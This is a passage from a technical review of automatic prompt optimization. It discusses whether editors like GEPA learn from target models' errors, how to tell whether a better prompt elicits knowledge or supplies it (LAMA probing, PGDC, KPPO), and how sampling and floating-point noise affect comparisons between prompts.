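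*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a similar case on Terminal-Bench. GEPA's prompt for a software agent grew from 5 lines to 195. Much of the new text was lessons for particular named tasks, such as the exact folder and web status code that the checking program required, or phrases it searched for in the output. General knowledge of programming wouldn't have supplied these details, and they may not help with any other task.

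Errors were much less useful on GPQA. Eight strategies found a prompt that beat the seed on the validation questions but scored 0.4 to 3.6 points below it on the test. LLM-judge gained 1.1 points, but it kept the seed prompt, so the gain is only variation between runs. No-examples gained 5.3 points in validation and lost 3.6 on the test, which suggests selection error. Seeing three mistakes about organic chemistry is little help with a question on quantum mechanics, and the seed prompt already got 65.3% right.

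Instructions about domain knowledge made little difference on GPQA. The With-knowledge instruction told the editor to record the facts and formulas that the examples revealed, while No-knowledge told it to record only methods and answer formats. Scores fell by 0.9 points with the first instruction and 0.7 with the second, even though the With-knowledge prompt included rules about reaction mechanisms and quantum states. Across all five datasets, With-knowledge scored 0.9 points higher than No-knowledge, mostly because of HotpotQA.

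On HotpotQA, it is hard to tell whether the gains came from the editor learning from errors. Zhou and Cheng gave the target model only three of each question's ten paragraphs, so the passages often lacked a needed fact. Three strategies improved on the seed prompt, and all three final prompts told the target model to use its own knowledge when the passages were insufficient. The editor might have inferred this from failures, but the task description already warned that the facts might be missing. The best of the three prompts came from the fifth round of the Alternating strategy, when the editor saw no examples, although it may have been revising a prompt from a round with examples.

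The LLM-judge condition tested whether a model could use the same evidence to choose among new prompts. It gained 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for Natural-mix, which chose by test runs. It also needed an average of 16 rounds to improve on the prompt it was revising, while Natural-mix needed about four. This may be partly because the judge had fewer chances to find an improvement, and not only because it judged poorly. It picked one of the five new prompts in each round, while Natural-mix tested all five.

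### A defect that the editor never named

An editor can also see many real errors and still miss their cause. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used what they describe as GEPA's official seed prompt for GSM8K. The prompt required the target model to fill in two fields in order, `final_answer` and then `solution_pad`, so it had to give its answer before its working.

That order is a serious defect. A language model writes from left to right, so the target had to give its answer before doing any working, and the working could then only justify that answer. With Qwen3-4B as the target, the seed scored 23.81%. Swapping the two fields by hand raised the score to 85.59%.

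GEPA never made that swap. With Qwen3-8B as the editor, its final prompt scored 13.50%. The editor read eight answers at a time and attributed errors to the target's reasoning, its arithmetic or unclear instructions. It added advice such as that a "round trip" covers the distance twice, and that 250 + 375 + 320 equals 945, not 940. None of its diagnoses mentioned the order of the fields, and neither did those of GPT-4o mini when it was used as the editor instead.

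The fall to 13.50% deserves less weight than the failure to recover. GEPA's best prompt had scored 38% on 50 validation questions. Chance probably doesn't explain so large a gap, and Liu and colleagues don't account for it. With GPT-4o mini as the editor, GEPA finished at 23.43%, almost exactly its starting score.

The editor missed the defect partly because every answer, right or wrong, had its fields in the same order, so comparing answers couldn't reveal that the order mattered. The errors it could see were wrong sums and misread questions, which are natural things to correct. The seed prompt also warned that any deviation from the format would cause an error, which gave the editor a reason to leave the format alone. To find the cause, the editor had to already know that a model should work through a problem before answering, and apply that knowledge to what looked like mere formatting.

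Liu and colleagues' own method, VISTA, separates diagnosis from rewriting. One agent proposes three labeled hypotheses about why the target failed, and another rewrites the prompt once for each. The search tests the rewrites and keeps the best, and it sometimes restarts from a blank prompt. VISTA reached 87.57% from the same defective seed.

Separation alone does not explain that result. VISTA's hypotheses usually come from a short list of failure types that the researchers wrote in advance, and the first entry is the correct diagnosis in this case, an output format that puts the final answer before the reasoning. Without the list, VISTA had to generate its own hypotheses and scored 22.97%, slightly below the seed. Adding restarts and parallel candidates to GEPA brought it to only 20.17%, and adding the list as well brought it to 79.98%.

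So the model could use the right diagnosis once someone supplied it, but didn't think of it unaided. It may not even have needed to read the errors closely to use the list. In the first round, VISTA tried the field-order hypothesis and validation accuracy rose from 30% to 78%. A program that tried each repair on the list in turn and kept whichever raised the score would probably have found the same fix.

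The same failure occurred with a seed that had a field for the final answer but none for working. GEPA raised the score from 20.67% to 21.68%, while VISTA raised it to 85.67%. When the seed had the fields in the right order, GEPA scored 86.53% and VISTA 87.34%, so VISTA's advantage almost disappeared. On AIME, with GPT-4.1 mini as the target, the field order hardly mattered, and the methods differed by only 2 to 7 points on a test of 30 problems.

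### Why real errors so often made little difference

Weak reflection is one possible explanation, and the field-order defect is the best evidence for it. But that defect was unusually hard to see in the errors. When the errors made the problem obvious, as with "EEEEE", a 9-billion-parameter editor found it. Several newer methods are designed to make causes easier to see. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) pairs a failed attempt with an earlier success on the same task, so the editor can compare them instead of guessing. Koh and colleagues contrast failures with successes for the same reason. Neither method would have exposed the field-order defect, because the successes had it too.

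Editors may also see too few errors. Ma and colleagues showed four at a time and Zhou and Cheng showed three, which is a small sample for inferring a general weakness. The choice of examples does seem to matter a little. In *AdaGEPA* (2026), replacing one example at random left average progress during the search almost unchanged, while choosing the replacement deliberately improved the final score by 1.12 points over random choice. Effects of that size can't explain the failure on GSM8K. The editor there read eight answers per round, and more answers in the same format would have shown the same order of fields.

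A third explanation is that the editor already knew enough. GPT-4 didn't need to see Llama's mistakes to know that people count "an orange" as one orange, and the invented errors still showed it real questions with correct answers. This also fits the experiment by Melcer and colleagues, in which wrong answer keys did no significant harm. On this view, real errors should help most when they contain something the editor couldn't have guessed, such as a grader's quirks or the phrases a checking program looks for, and the clearest benefits do appear in those cases.

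This explanation accounts for more of the results than the others do, but it also needs part of the first explanation. The editors on GSM8K very likely had prior knowledge that working should come before an answer, since this is standard prompting advice, but they failed to apply it to the format they were given. Relevant knowledge is therefore not enough if nothing in the errors triggers its use.

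The experiments may also be too insensitive to detect a real benefit. *REFLEX* (2026) gives an example from outside prompt search, in which a model acts as a critic while a system learns to control a simulated two-part swinging arm. The critic saw a picture of the arm's actual behavior, a picture from a different attempt, or a blank image. All ten searches in each condition reached the target score, but they needed an average of 5.5 model calls with the true picture, 9.5 with the blank one and 14.7 with the wrong one. Comparing only final scores would have missed most of that difference. Ma and colleagues, however, did compare progress over time, and found similar curves with real and invented errors on three of their four tasks.

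Large gains from editing don't show that the editor learned from errors either. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised accuracy on a set of math problems from 82.8% to 90.4%, fixing 22 of 250 answers and breaking 3. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but without a search in which the editor saw no errors, we can't tell whether it came from reading the errors or from general advice about mathematics.

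A better experiment would test new prompts the same way in every condition and vary only whether the editor reads real errors, invented errors or none. It would include some tasks with an arbitrary rule that nobody could guess, and others where general knowledge is enough. If editors already know enough, real errors should help only with the arbitrary rules. If reflection is weak, real errors should help little even there. If editors see too few errors, the benefit should grow with the number shown. The experiment would also need more searches than Zhou and Cheng ran, which was one for each strategy and dataset. If scores from repeated searches had a standard deviation of four points, each condition would need about 28 searches to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point benefit.

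## Whether a better prompt reveals knowledge or supplies it

Whether a successful search shows that the target model already had the ability depends on what the prompt added. When an editor tells the target to write "E" instead of "EEEEE", the higher score is good evidence that the target could already do the mathematics, but other additions are harder to judge.

### Five prompts for one task

Suppose a target model does badly on questions about regular polygons, such as "How large is each angle of a regular octagon?" (135 degrees), and each of these prompts, used alone, raises its accuracy to 95%.

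| What the prompt adds | Example | What the target still has to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| An output format | "Give only a number, in degrees." | The geometry and the arithmetic |
| A cue to reason | "Work step by step." | The steps, the geometry and the arithmetic |
| A general strategy | "Divide the figure into simpler figures whose angles you know." | That an octagon divides into six triangles, that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, and the arithmetic |
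| A formula | "Each angle is 180(n − 2)/n degrees, where n is the number of sides." | The number of sides and the arithmetic |
| A list of answers | "Square 90, pentagon 108, hexagon 120, octagon 135 ..." | Finding the right entry |

A rise under the format or "Work step by step" is elicitation, and a rise under the list of answers is provision.

The formula is the hard case because it gives new knowledge to a target that never learned it, but only reminds a target that learned it and didn't use it. The prompt's wording and the rise in score are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing what the target can do without the formula in the prompt, for example by asking for the formula in a fresh conversation. A correct reply suggests that the prompt was a reminder, but a wrong reply is weaker evidence that it supplied new knowledge, because the target may have learned the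 formula and still fail to recall it when asked that way. The strategy raises the same doubt to a lesser degree, since it contains a method but no facts about polygons.

It helps to name the exact ability in question. When the target answers correctly with the formula in its prompt, it still shows that it knows how many sides an octagon has and can do the arithmetic. We can safely conclude that it already had whatever the right-hand column lists. Labeling part of a prompt as a format instruction doesn't rule out that it supplies knowledge, because a hint can look like a format instruction. For example, "Give a whole number between 130 and 140" nearly answers the octagon question.

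Researchers who retrain models face a similar problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already accessible behaviors more likely from training that expands the range of behaviors a model can access. Learning from demonstrations and learning from rewards can each have either effect.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain why a small hint can have a large effect on a model that already has the ability. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. Picking one of *m* rules that a model already knows takes log₂ *m* bits, so 10 bits are enough for 1,024 rules. Writing out the answers to 200 questions with four equally likely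 options takes 400 bits. A short prompt that helps on thousands of varied questions therefore can't list the answers, but it can contain a pattern that many of them share.

### How factual probing ran into the problem

That possibility complicated research on how many facts language models learn in training. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a test of facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. A person writes one sentence for each relation, and the model fills in the blank, as in "Dante was born in ___." The most widely used part of LAMA covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, got 31.1% of them right with the handwritten sentences. Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound, because better sentences might draw out more facts.

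Other researchers then searched for better sentences, using a separate set of facts to guide the search. AutoPrompt (2020) puts a few placeholder words after the subject. It then replaces them one at a time with words that, according to a gradient calculation, should make the correct answers more probable. The resulting prompts are often unreadable. For example, the one for a person's citizenship included the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

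Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt, which doesn't require the prompt to consist of words at all. A language model turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, before processing it. OptiPrompt adjusts such vectors directly and leaves the model's weights alone. For each relation, it minimizes

$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D}\log P(o\mid t(s))$$

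where *D* is the set of training facts, *s* is a subject ("Dante"), *o* is the correct object ("Florence"), and *t*(*s*) is the prompt with the subject filled in. The loss falls as BERT gives the correct objects higher probabilities.

BERT's accuracy rose to 48.6%. This suggested that BERT had learned far more facts than the handwritten sentences revealed, because none of the training facts appeared in LAMA, and learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help predict where John Donne was born.

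Facts of the same kind share patterns. For the relation linking things to their continents, 72% of the answers were Antarctica, and for native languages, 60% were French. Zhong and colleagues found that always guessing the most common training answer for each relation scored 17.3%. A naive Bayes classifier scored 24.6% without any language model, using a simple method that also counts which words in a subject's name go with which answers. It predicted, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

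An optimized prompt could pick up the same patterns and lead BERT to answer correctly about facts it had never learned. We can't correct for this by subtracting 24.6 from 48.6, because BERT may also have known many of the facts that the classifier guessed.

### What the random-weight controls rule out

Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts exploit such patterns by running the searches on two versions of BERT, one with all its weights randomized and the other with only the vectors that represent words randomized. OptiPrompt still drew some correct answers from both. A network with random weights contains no facts, so its correct answers must have come through the prompt from the facts it was trained on. In most cases, the prompt had made the network give the most common answer for the relation.

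A correct answer about an unseen fact may therefore have come from the prompt rather than the model. The control doesn't show how many of the real BERT's answers came from the prompt, and it can understate the problem. AutoPrompt got 0% from the fully random network, but with the real BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for positions that people held produced "bishop" for every person in the test. AutoPrompt's developers had tried to prevent this by discarding prompts that contained correct answers or proper nouns, so checking a prompt for answers is not enough to rule out the problem.

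*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar result for GPT-2. Prompts tuned on a version with random weights did barely better than always giving the most common label, and they seem to have learned that label from the training examples.

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models could predict it from the training facts alone. The models were the naive Bayes classifier and the two damaged BERTs after ordinary training on those facts.

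| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt scored 34.1 points higher than the handwritten sentences on easy facts and 8.7 points higher on hard ones. Given the sizes of the two groups, roughly two thirds of its overall gain came from facts that the training data could have supplied. AutoPrompt gained only 2.4 points on the hard facts, so most of its improvement may also have come from the training data.

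The 8.7 points are the best evidence that OptiPrompt also drew out real knowledge. For the place where the Canadian politician William Lyon Mackenzie King worked, BERT predicted "Canada" with the handwritten sentence, "Montreal" with AutoPrompt and, correctly, "Ottawa" with OptiPrompt. The division between easy and hard facts is rough, though. BERT got 41.5% of the easy facts right with the handwritten sentences, which used no training facts, so it had probably learned some of those facts in pretraining. Some hard facts may also follow patterns that all three models missed.

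*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) describes two later remedies. One is a version of LAMA in which every answer is equally common. The other changes the method so that all possible answers are equally probable when the prompt names no subject.

Prompts can still bias current models toward one answer. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that seem unrelated to the task but still steer a model. Some made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on 99.7% of GPQA questions without explicitly telling it to. If a test's answer key favored A, an ordinary search for the most accurate prompt could select one like these.

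### Searching without changing the question

A network with random weights is a poor control for prompts in plain English because it hasn't learned English. Another control is to search for prompts that elicit false answers and see whether the search succeeds. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this control for their method, PGDC, in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*.

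They define a model's *knowledge boundary* by whether any wording works. A fact lies inside the boundary if at least one wording of the question makes the correct answer more probable than a threshold, which must be above one half. PGDC looks for such a wording by minimizing

$$\Phi(X)=L(X,A)+\lambda_1 R(X,Q)+\lambda_2\,\delta(X)$$

Here *X* is the prompt, *Q* the original question and *A* the correct answer. *L* is low when the model is likely to produce the answer. *R* measures how far the model's internal representation of the prompt has moved from that of the original question, and so penalizes changes of meaning. The last term, *δ*, keeps the prompt's vectors close to those of real words. The two λs weight these penalties. PGDC changes the vectors a little at a time and replaces a vector with a real word when it gets close enough to that word's vector.

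OptiPrompt learns one prompt per relation, but PGDC writes a separate prompt for each fact, with that fact's answer as the target. Without the penalty for changing the prompt's meaning, nothing would stop PGDC from forcing the model to give that answer. Yin and colleagues therefore ran it on true facts and on a large set of false ones. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave the target answer.

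| Method | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, chosen at random | 34.4% | 1.3% |
| Any of several ready-made paraphrases | 54.8% | 3.3% |
| PGDC | 71.4% | 3.4% |

AutoPrompt reached 88% on the false facts, so it could usually make Llama 2 give a chosen answer even when that answer was false. A high AutoPrompt score on true facts would therefore be weak evidence that Llama 2 had learned them.

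The control is less conclusive about true facts that the model never learned. A false answer often competes with a true one that the model has learned, but a lucky guess about an obscure plant may have no competitor. PGDC also scored 0% on a set of invented biological facts, which partly answers this objection.

One of PGDC's successes shows how a rewritten prompt can hint at the answer. PGDC changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of ___", for which the answer was indigo, to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye ___". Yin and colleagues present this as leaving the model room to reason. But a model that knew nothing about the plant could now guess indigo, because it is a famous natural dye. A simple check would be to remove the plant's name. If the model still answered "indigo", the new wording could have supplied the answer.

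Human judges read 200 samples and found that 80% to 86% of PGDC's prompts kept the original meaning, depending on the model, with 83% for Llama 2. If the same share of the successful prompts kept their meaning, and we count only those, the 71.4% falls to about 59%. That is still above the 54.8% from ready-made paraphrases, but most of the improvement is gone.

Counting a fact as known after a single success can also overstate what a model knows. Yin and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether statements were true, using several wordings of each, and counted a statement as known if any wording got a "yes". By this measure, the model appeared to know 44.2% of the true statements and 36.5% of the false ones.

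### What current models have stored and can't recall

A prompt search has more knowledge to elicit in newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two with the fact's object as the answer and two with its subject. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time.

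Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't state directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts that they hadn't stored. None of the questions required combining several facts, so thinking most likely helped the models find what they had already learned. If adding "Work step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy, it can therefore be because the prompt elicits stored knowledge, even when the questions are purely factual.

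The storage test could supply knowledge, since a passage may give away how it continues. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that readers shouldn't be able to guess. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, failed the test on 85% of the facts when given the same passages, which also suggests that the passages don't give most of them away. But a stronger model can infer more from a passage, so some of the 95–98% may still be good guesses.

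Researchers often check whether a model has memorized a benchmark by giving it the start of a question and seeing whether it can write the rest. This raises a related problem, because the start sometimes determines the rest, as when the last words repeat a quantity already defined. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) uses other models as a control, flagging a completion only if it closely matches the original and models from other families typically fail to match it. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, this check still flagged 10–12% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B, but at most 3.4% for any model outside the Qwen2.5 family.

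Likewise, if a model that lacks some knowledge answers correctly when given a prompt found by search, the prompt probably contains that knowledge.

### Prompts that deliberately add facts

Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond Elicitation* that searching for better instructions is the wrong approach when the target lacks knowledge. Their method, KPPO, deliberately puts facts into the prompt. At each step, the target answers five training questions. An editor explains the failures, names the missing knowledge and writes new prompts that include it. KPPO keeps a prompt only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong on the ten most recent questions, and it prefers prompts that change fewer answers overall. The facts accumulate under headings and subheadings over 60 steps.

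The KPPO paper reports tests on 15 tasks from medicine, law and finance. It compares KPPO with methods including OPRO, ProTeGi (which the paper calls APO) and PromptAgent, which plans its edits with a tree search.

| Prompt or method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 60.1% | 57.5% |
| OPRO | 61.5% | 58.4% |
| APO | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| PromptAgent | 60.8% | 58.4% |
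| Summary of ten training questions | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Web search, used to check and edit answers | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| KPPO | 67.6% | 64.9% |

OPRO, APO and PromptAgent changed the average by between −1.6 and +1.4 points. KPPO gained about 7.5 points over the simple prompt, and about 6 over the best of the other prompt optimizers, including longer runs of APO and PromptAgent. With roughly 1,500 test questions per target, the standard error of each average is a little over one point, so chance could plausibly explain OPRO's gain but probably doesn't explain KPPO's.

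The facts came from DeepSeek-V3, which also edited the prompts. It is much larger than either target model and very probably has more knowledge of these subjects, although Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include DeepSeek-V3's scores. It used only its own knowledge and the training questions with their answers, so the final scores partly measure DeepSeek-V3's knowledge. In an audit, Gemini 3 Pro and human checkers judged 92.5% of the added facts accurate. KPPO's prompts for Llama contained an average of 57 domain facts on the six tasks where Xu and colleagues counted them, so a typical prompt probably included about four false ones.

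The clearest case of a prompt supplying knowledge is a test on medical codes, where Llama's accuracy rose from 28.3% to 51.7%. One of the facts added to the prompt was that "0Z" at the end of a certain kind of procedure code means that the procedure used no device. This convention is arbitrary, so a model that never learned it can't work it out.

KPPO's gain might be smaller with randomly chosen training questions, because Xu and colleagues selected those that most resembled the test questions. When they showed Llama the most similar training questions as examples, without KPPO, its accuracy on medical codes rose to 46.7%, most of the way to KPPO's result. But on average over the 15 tasks, adding these examples made both target models perform worse, so near-copies of test questions can't explain KPPO's overall gain.

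The methods do not divide neatly into those that elicit knowledge and those that supply it, so what a prompt contains matters more than which method produced it. PromptAgent's prompts also contained domain facts, about eight on average. One of its longer runs raised Qwen's accuracy on medical codes from 35.0% to 50.0%, close to KPPO's 53.3%.

Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether the targets could already state the added facts. Llama got 76.9% of the pharmacology questions right with the simple prompt, so KPPO's prompt probably included some pharmacology that Llama had already learned. Having the target write its own prompts is one way to separate such reminders from new facts. In Zhou and Cheng's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B was both editor and target, so the target had also stored any facts that the editor recalled from training. On GPQA, telling that editor to add domain knowledge didn't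 help. This fits the view that KPPO needed an editor with more knowledge than the target, but the two studies used different tasks and models.

### When a better score needs no knowledge at all

A higher score after someone adds facts to a prompt doesn't prove that the facts caused the increase. Batorski and colleagues had a model write prompts about topics such as rituals, sealed rooms and night watches. A filter rejected any prompt that used words from the subject being tested, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. The prompts still included instructions for the target model to answer the question directly and in a particular format.

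With Qwen3.5-27B as the target, the best handwritten prompt scored 41.1% on GPQA, while the unrelated prompts averaged 54.4% and prompts made mostly of gibberish averaged 55.2%. Across seven benchmarks, the unrelated prompts averaged 73.2%, against 60.1% for the best handwritten prompt and 68.0% for PromptWizard, an optimizer that writes task-specific prompts. The unrelated prompts contain no science or mathematics, so their gains must be elicitation in the broad sense.

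The unrelated prompts may have helped by fixing badly formatted or unfinished answers rather than by making the model reason better. The handwritten prompts may have led to such answers, since they scored only 47–83% on GSM8K, which is surprisingly low for a model of this size. With the two smallest models, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse on average than the best handwritten prompt.

The result also appears in older models. Across five comparisons in *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023), prompts made of random words averaged only 0.2 to 2.2 points below prompts written for the task. An experiment like KPPO's therefore needs a control prompt with the same layout and length but irrelevant facts.

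### A test for a rise in score

Held-out questions are the usual safeguard against leaked answers. *P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, correctly argues that selecting prompts on separate questions discards any that merely store training answers. But prompts can still exploit patterns shared by the two sets, as they did on LAMA, whose training and test facts were also separate.

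Direct inspection catches other leaks. *AgentGrad* (2026) used a model to look for leaked answers at each stage of a prompt search. The model found leaks in 11.5% of the criticisms of single examples and in none of the general criticisms drawn from them. However, 3 of the 48 final prompts contained details of particular examples. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) rejects prompts that share too much wording with the correct answer. To catch subtler leaks, it also has a model try to reconstruct the answer from the prompt.

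These checks and the controls above suggest a procedure for anyone who sees a score rise after a prompt search:

1. Confirm the rise on held-out questions. Then see how well a simple program can predict the answers from the training examples alone. If it does as well as the target with its new prompt, the score is no evidence of knowledge.
2. Remove the part of each question that the answer depends on, such as the name of the plant, and keep the prompt. Correct answers that survive may have come from the prompt or from guessing.
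3. Rebuild the prompt in stages. Start with the output format, then add the strategy, then irrelevant facts, and finally replace those with the real facts. Measure accuracy at each stage.
4. If the real facts made a difference, quiz the target on them without the prompt, in several wordings and with time to reason. Facts that it can state were reminders.

Suppose a search raises accuracy from 40% to 70% and the first two checks find nothing wrong. The format alone gives 52%, adding the strategy gives 58%, irrelevant facts give 59%, and the real facts give 70%. The target could therefore score about 59% without being given any relevant facts. If the quiz shows that it already knew the facts behind 8 of the last 11 points, an evaluator can credit it with about 67%. The other three points count as knowledge the prompt supplied, unless a better quiz shows that the target knew those facts too.

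The stages can interact, so the gain credited to each may depend on the order in which they are added. A difference as small as one point means little unless it is measured over thousands of questions or many repeated runs.

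## Random outputs and the choice between prompts

Two tests of the same prompt can give different scores. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a case in which a search on AIME returned its seed prompt unedited. GPT-4o mini solved 4 of 30 problems in one test of that prompt and 3 in another. If two different prompts had received those scores, a search would have kept the higher-scoring one without good evidence that it was better.

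### Separating luck from real differences

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, give a formula that separates the two. Suppose a search has *N* prompts and tests them all on one question. Prompt *n* leads the target to the right answer with probability *pₙ*. The search runs each prompt *M* times and records the share of right answers, which equals *pₙ* plus an error *eₙ*. The error averages zero and has variance *vₙ*/*M*, where *vₙ* = *pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*) is the variance of a single run. A prompt's distance from the average observed score is then

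$$\hat r_n-\bar r=(p_n-\bar p)+(e_n-\bar e)$$

where a bar marks an average over the *N* prompts. Squaring this gives the square of each bracket and a product of the two. The product averages zero, because each error averages zero whatever the true probabilities are. Averaging the rest over prompts gives the expected spread of the observed scores:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)]=\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N^2M}\sum_{n}v_n}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar p)^2}_{\text{signal}}$$

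More runs shrink the noise but leave the signal unchanged.

If two prompts have true accuracies of 50% and 55% and each is run 100 times, the noise is ¼ × (0.25 + 0.2475)/100, or about 0.00124. Each prompt's true accuracy is 2.5 points from their average, so the signal is 0.025², or 0.000625. Chance therefore contributes about twice as much to the variance in observed scores as the real difference does. The gap between the observed scores averages 5 points but has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the worse prompt scores higher about 24% of the time.

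| Runs of each prompt | Noise | Signal | Worse prompt wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00124 | 0.000625 | 24% |
| 200 | 0.00062 | 0.000625 | 16% |
| 330 | 0.00038 | 0.000625 | 10% |
| 540 | 0.00023 | 0.000625 | 5% |
| 1,080 | 0.00012 | 0.000625 | 1% |

Halving the gap between two prompts' success rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to tell which prompt is better. Telling a 50% success rate from a 52.5% one with a 5% chance of error takes more than 2,000 runs of each prompt.

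### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) looks like an easy way out, but it doesn't make answers fully repeatable.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it stores as 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it stores as 1,240, so the order of addition changes the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order varies. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control.

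The resulting errors are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the top two candidates for the next token were "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Once one token differs, everything the model writes afterwards can differ too. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

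Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across setups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, it was 1.7 points. AIME has 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 math problems, the DeepSeek model's standard deviation was about one point. A 32-bit format reduced the variation on AIME to practically zero for both models.

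They recommend either 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run or, with enough computing power, averaging several runs at a higher temperature. Averaging is better for comparing prompts. If the target model answers a question correctly in 60% of sampled runs, a repeatable greedy run still scores either 0% or 100% on that question, and repeating it adds no information. A search that uses greedy decoding has to test more questions to average out that luck.

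### When more questions weaken the signal

With *K* questions and *M* runs of each, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)]=\frac{N-1}{N^2KM}\sum_{n}v_n+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar p)^2$$

If *pₙᵏ* is the chance that prompt *n* gets question *k* right, then *pₙ* is now the average of *pₙᵏ* over the questions, and *vₙ* is the average of *pₙᵏ*(1 − *pₙᵏ*). The noise depends on *KM*, the total number of runs per prompt, so extra questions reduce it just as extra runs do. But extra questions can also reduce the signal, as in this example.

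| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 60% |

On question 1 alone, the signal is 0.15², or 0.0225. On both questions together it is zero, because each prompt's advantage on one question cancels its disadvantage on the other.

Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write prompts, rewarding it when the target, an unchanged copy of the same model, did well with them. Scores rose steadily on instruction-following questions of the kind in IFBench but stayed flat on AIME 2024. GEPA also improved scores on the instruction-following questions but not on AIME. To find out why, they had the original model write 16 prompts and ran each one 128 times on every question. The differences between prompts were larger than the noise on the instruction-following questions and smaller than the noise on AIME.

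Adding questions shrank the signal on both AIME and the instruction-following questions. On AIME, the signal shrank faster than the noise, even with the number of runs per question fixed. On the instruction-following questions, the two shrank at about the same rate, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that a prompt that helps on one question tends to help on others. That is true only in comparison with AIME, since the signal wouldn't have shrunk at all if the same prompts had done better on every question.

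### Training on two questions

The p1 method keeps only the questions that best separate prompts. It estimates the signal for every pair of training questions by subtracting the noise from the observed spread, then trains the generator on the pair with the largest estimate. This table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on four later math competitions after training on different sets of AIME 2024 questions. HMMT, like AIME, is a high school contest.

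| Method and training questions | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | HMMT, Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 47.03 | 54.38 | 40.68 | 27.89 |
| GEPA, all 30 | 46.87 | 54.22 | 40.57 | 27.08 |
| Trained generator, all 30 | 47.24 | 54.58 | 40.26 | 27.04 |
| p1, questions 1 and 23 | 54.01 | 62.24 | 45.42 | 29.40 |
| p1, questions 17 and 27 | 50.10 | 57.24 | 42.34 | 28.27 |
| p1, questions 4, 5, 17 and 20 | 48.23 | 55.68 | 42.08 | 28.13 |
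| p1, question 23 | 47.81 | 55.21 | 41.25 | 27.98 |
| p1, question 25 | 44.95 | 51.25 | 38.59 | 26.09 |

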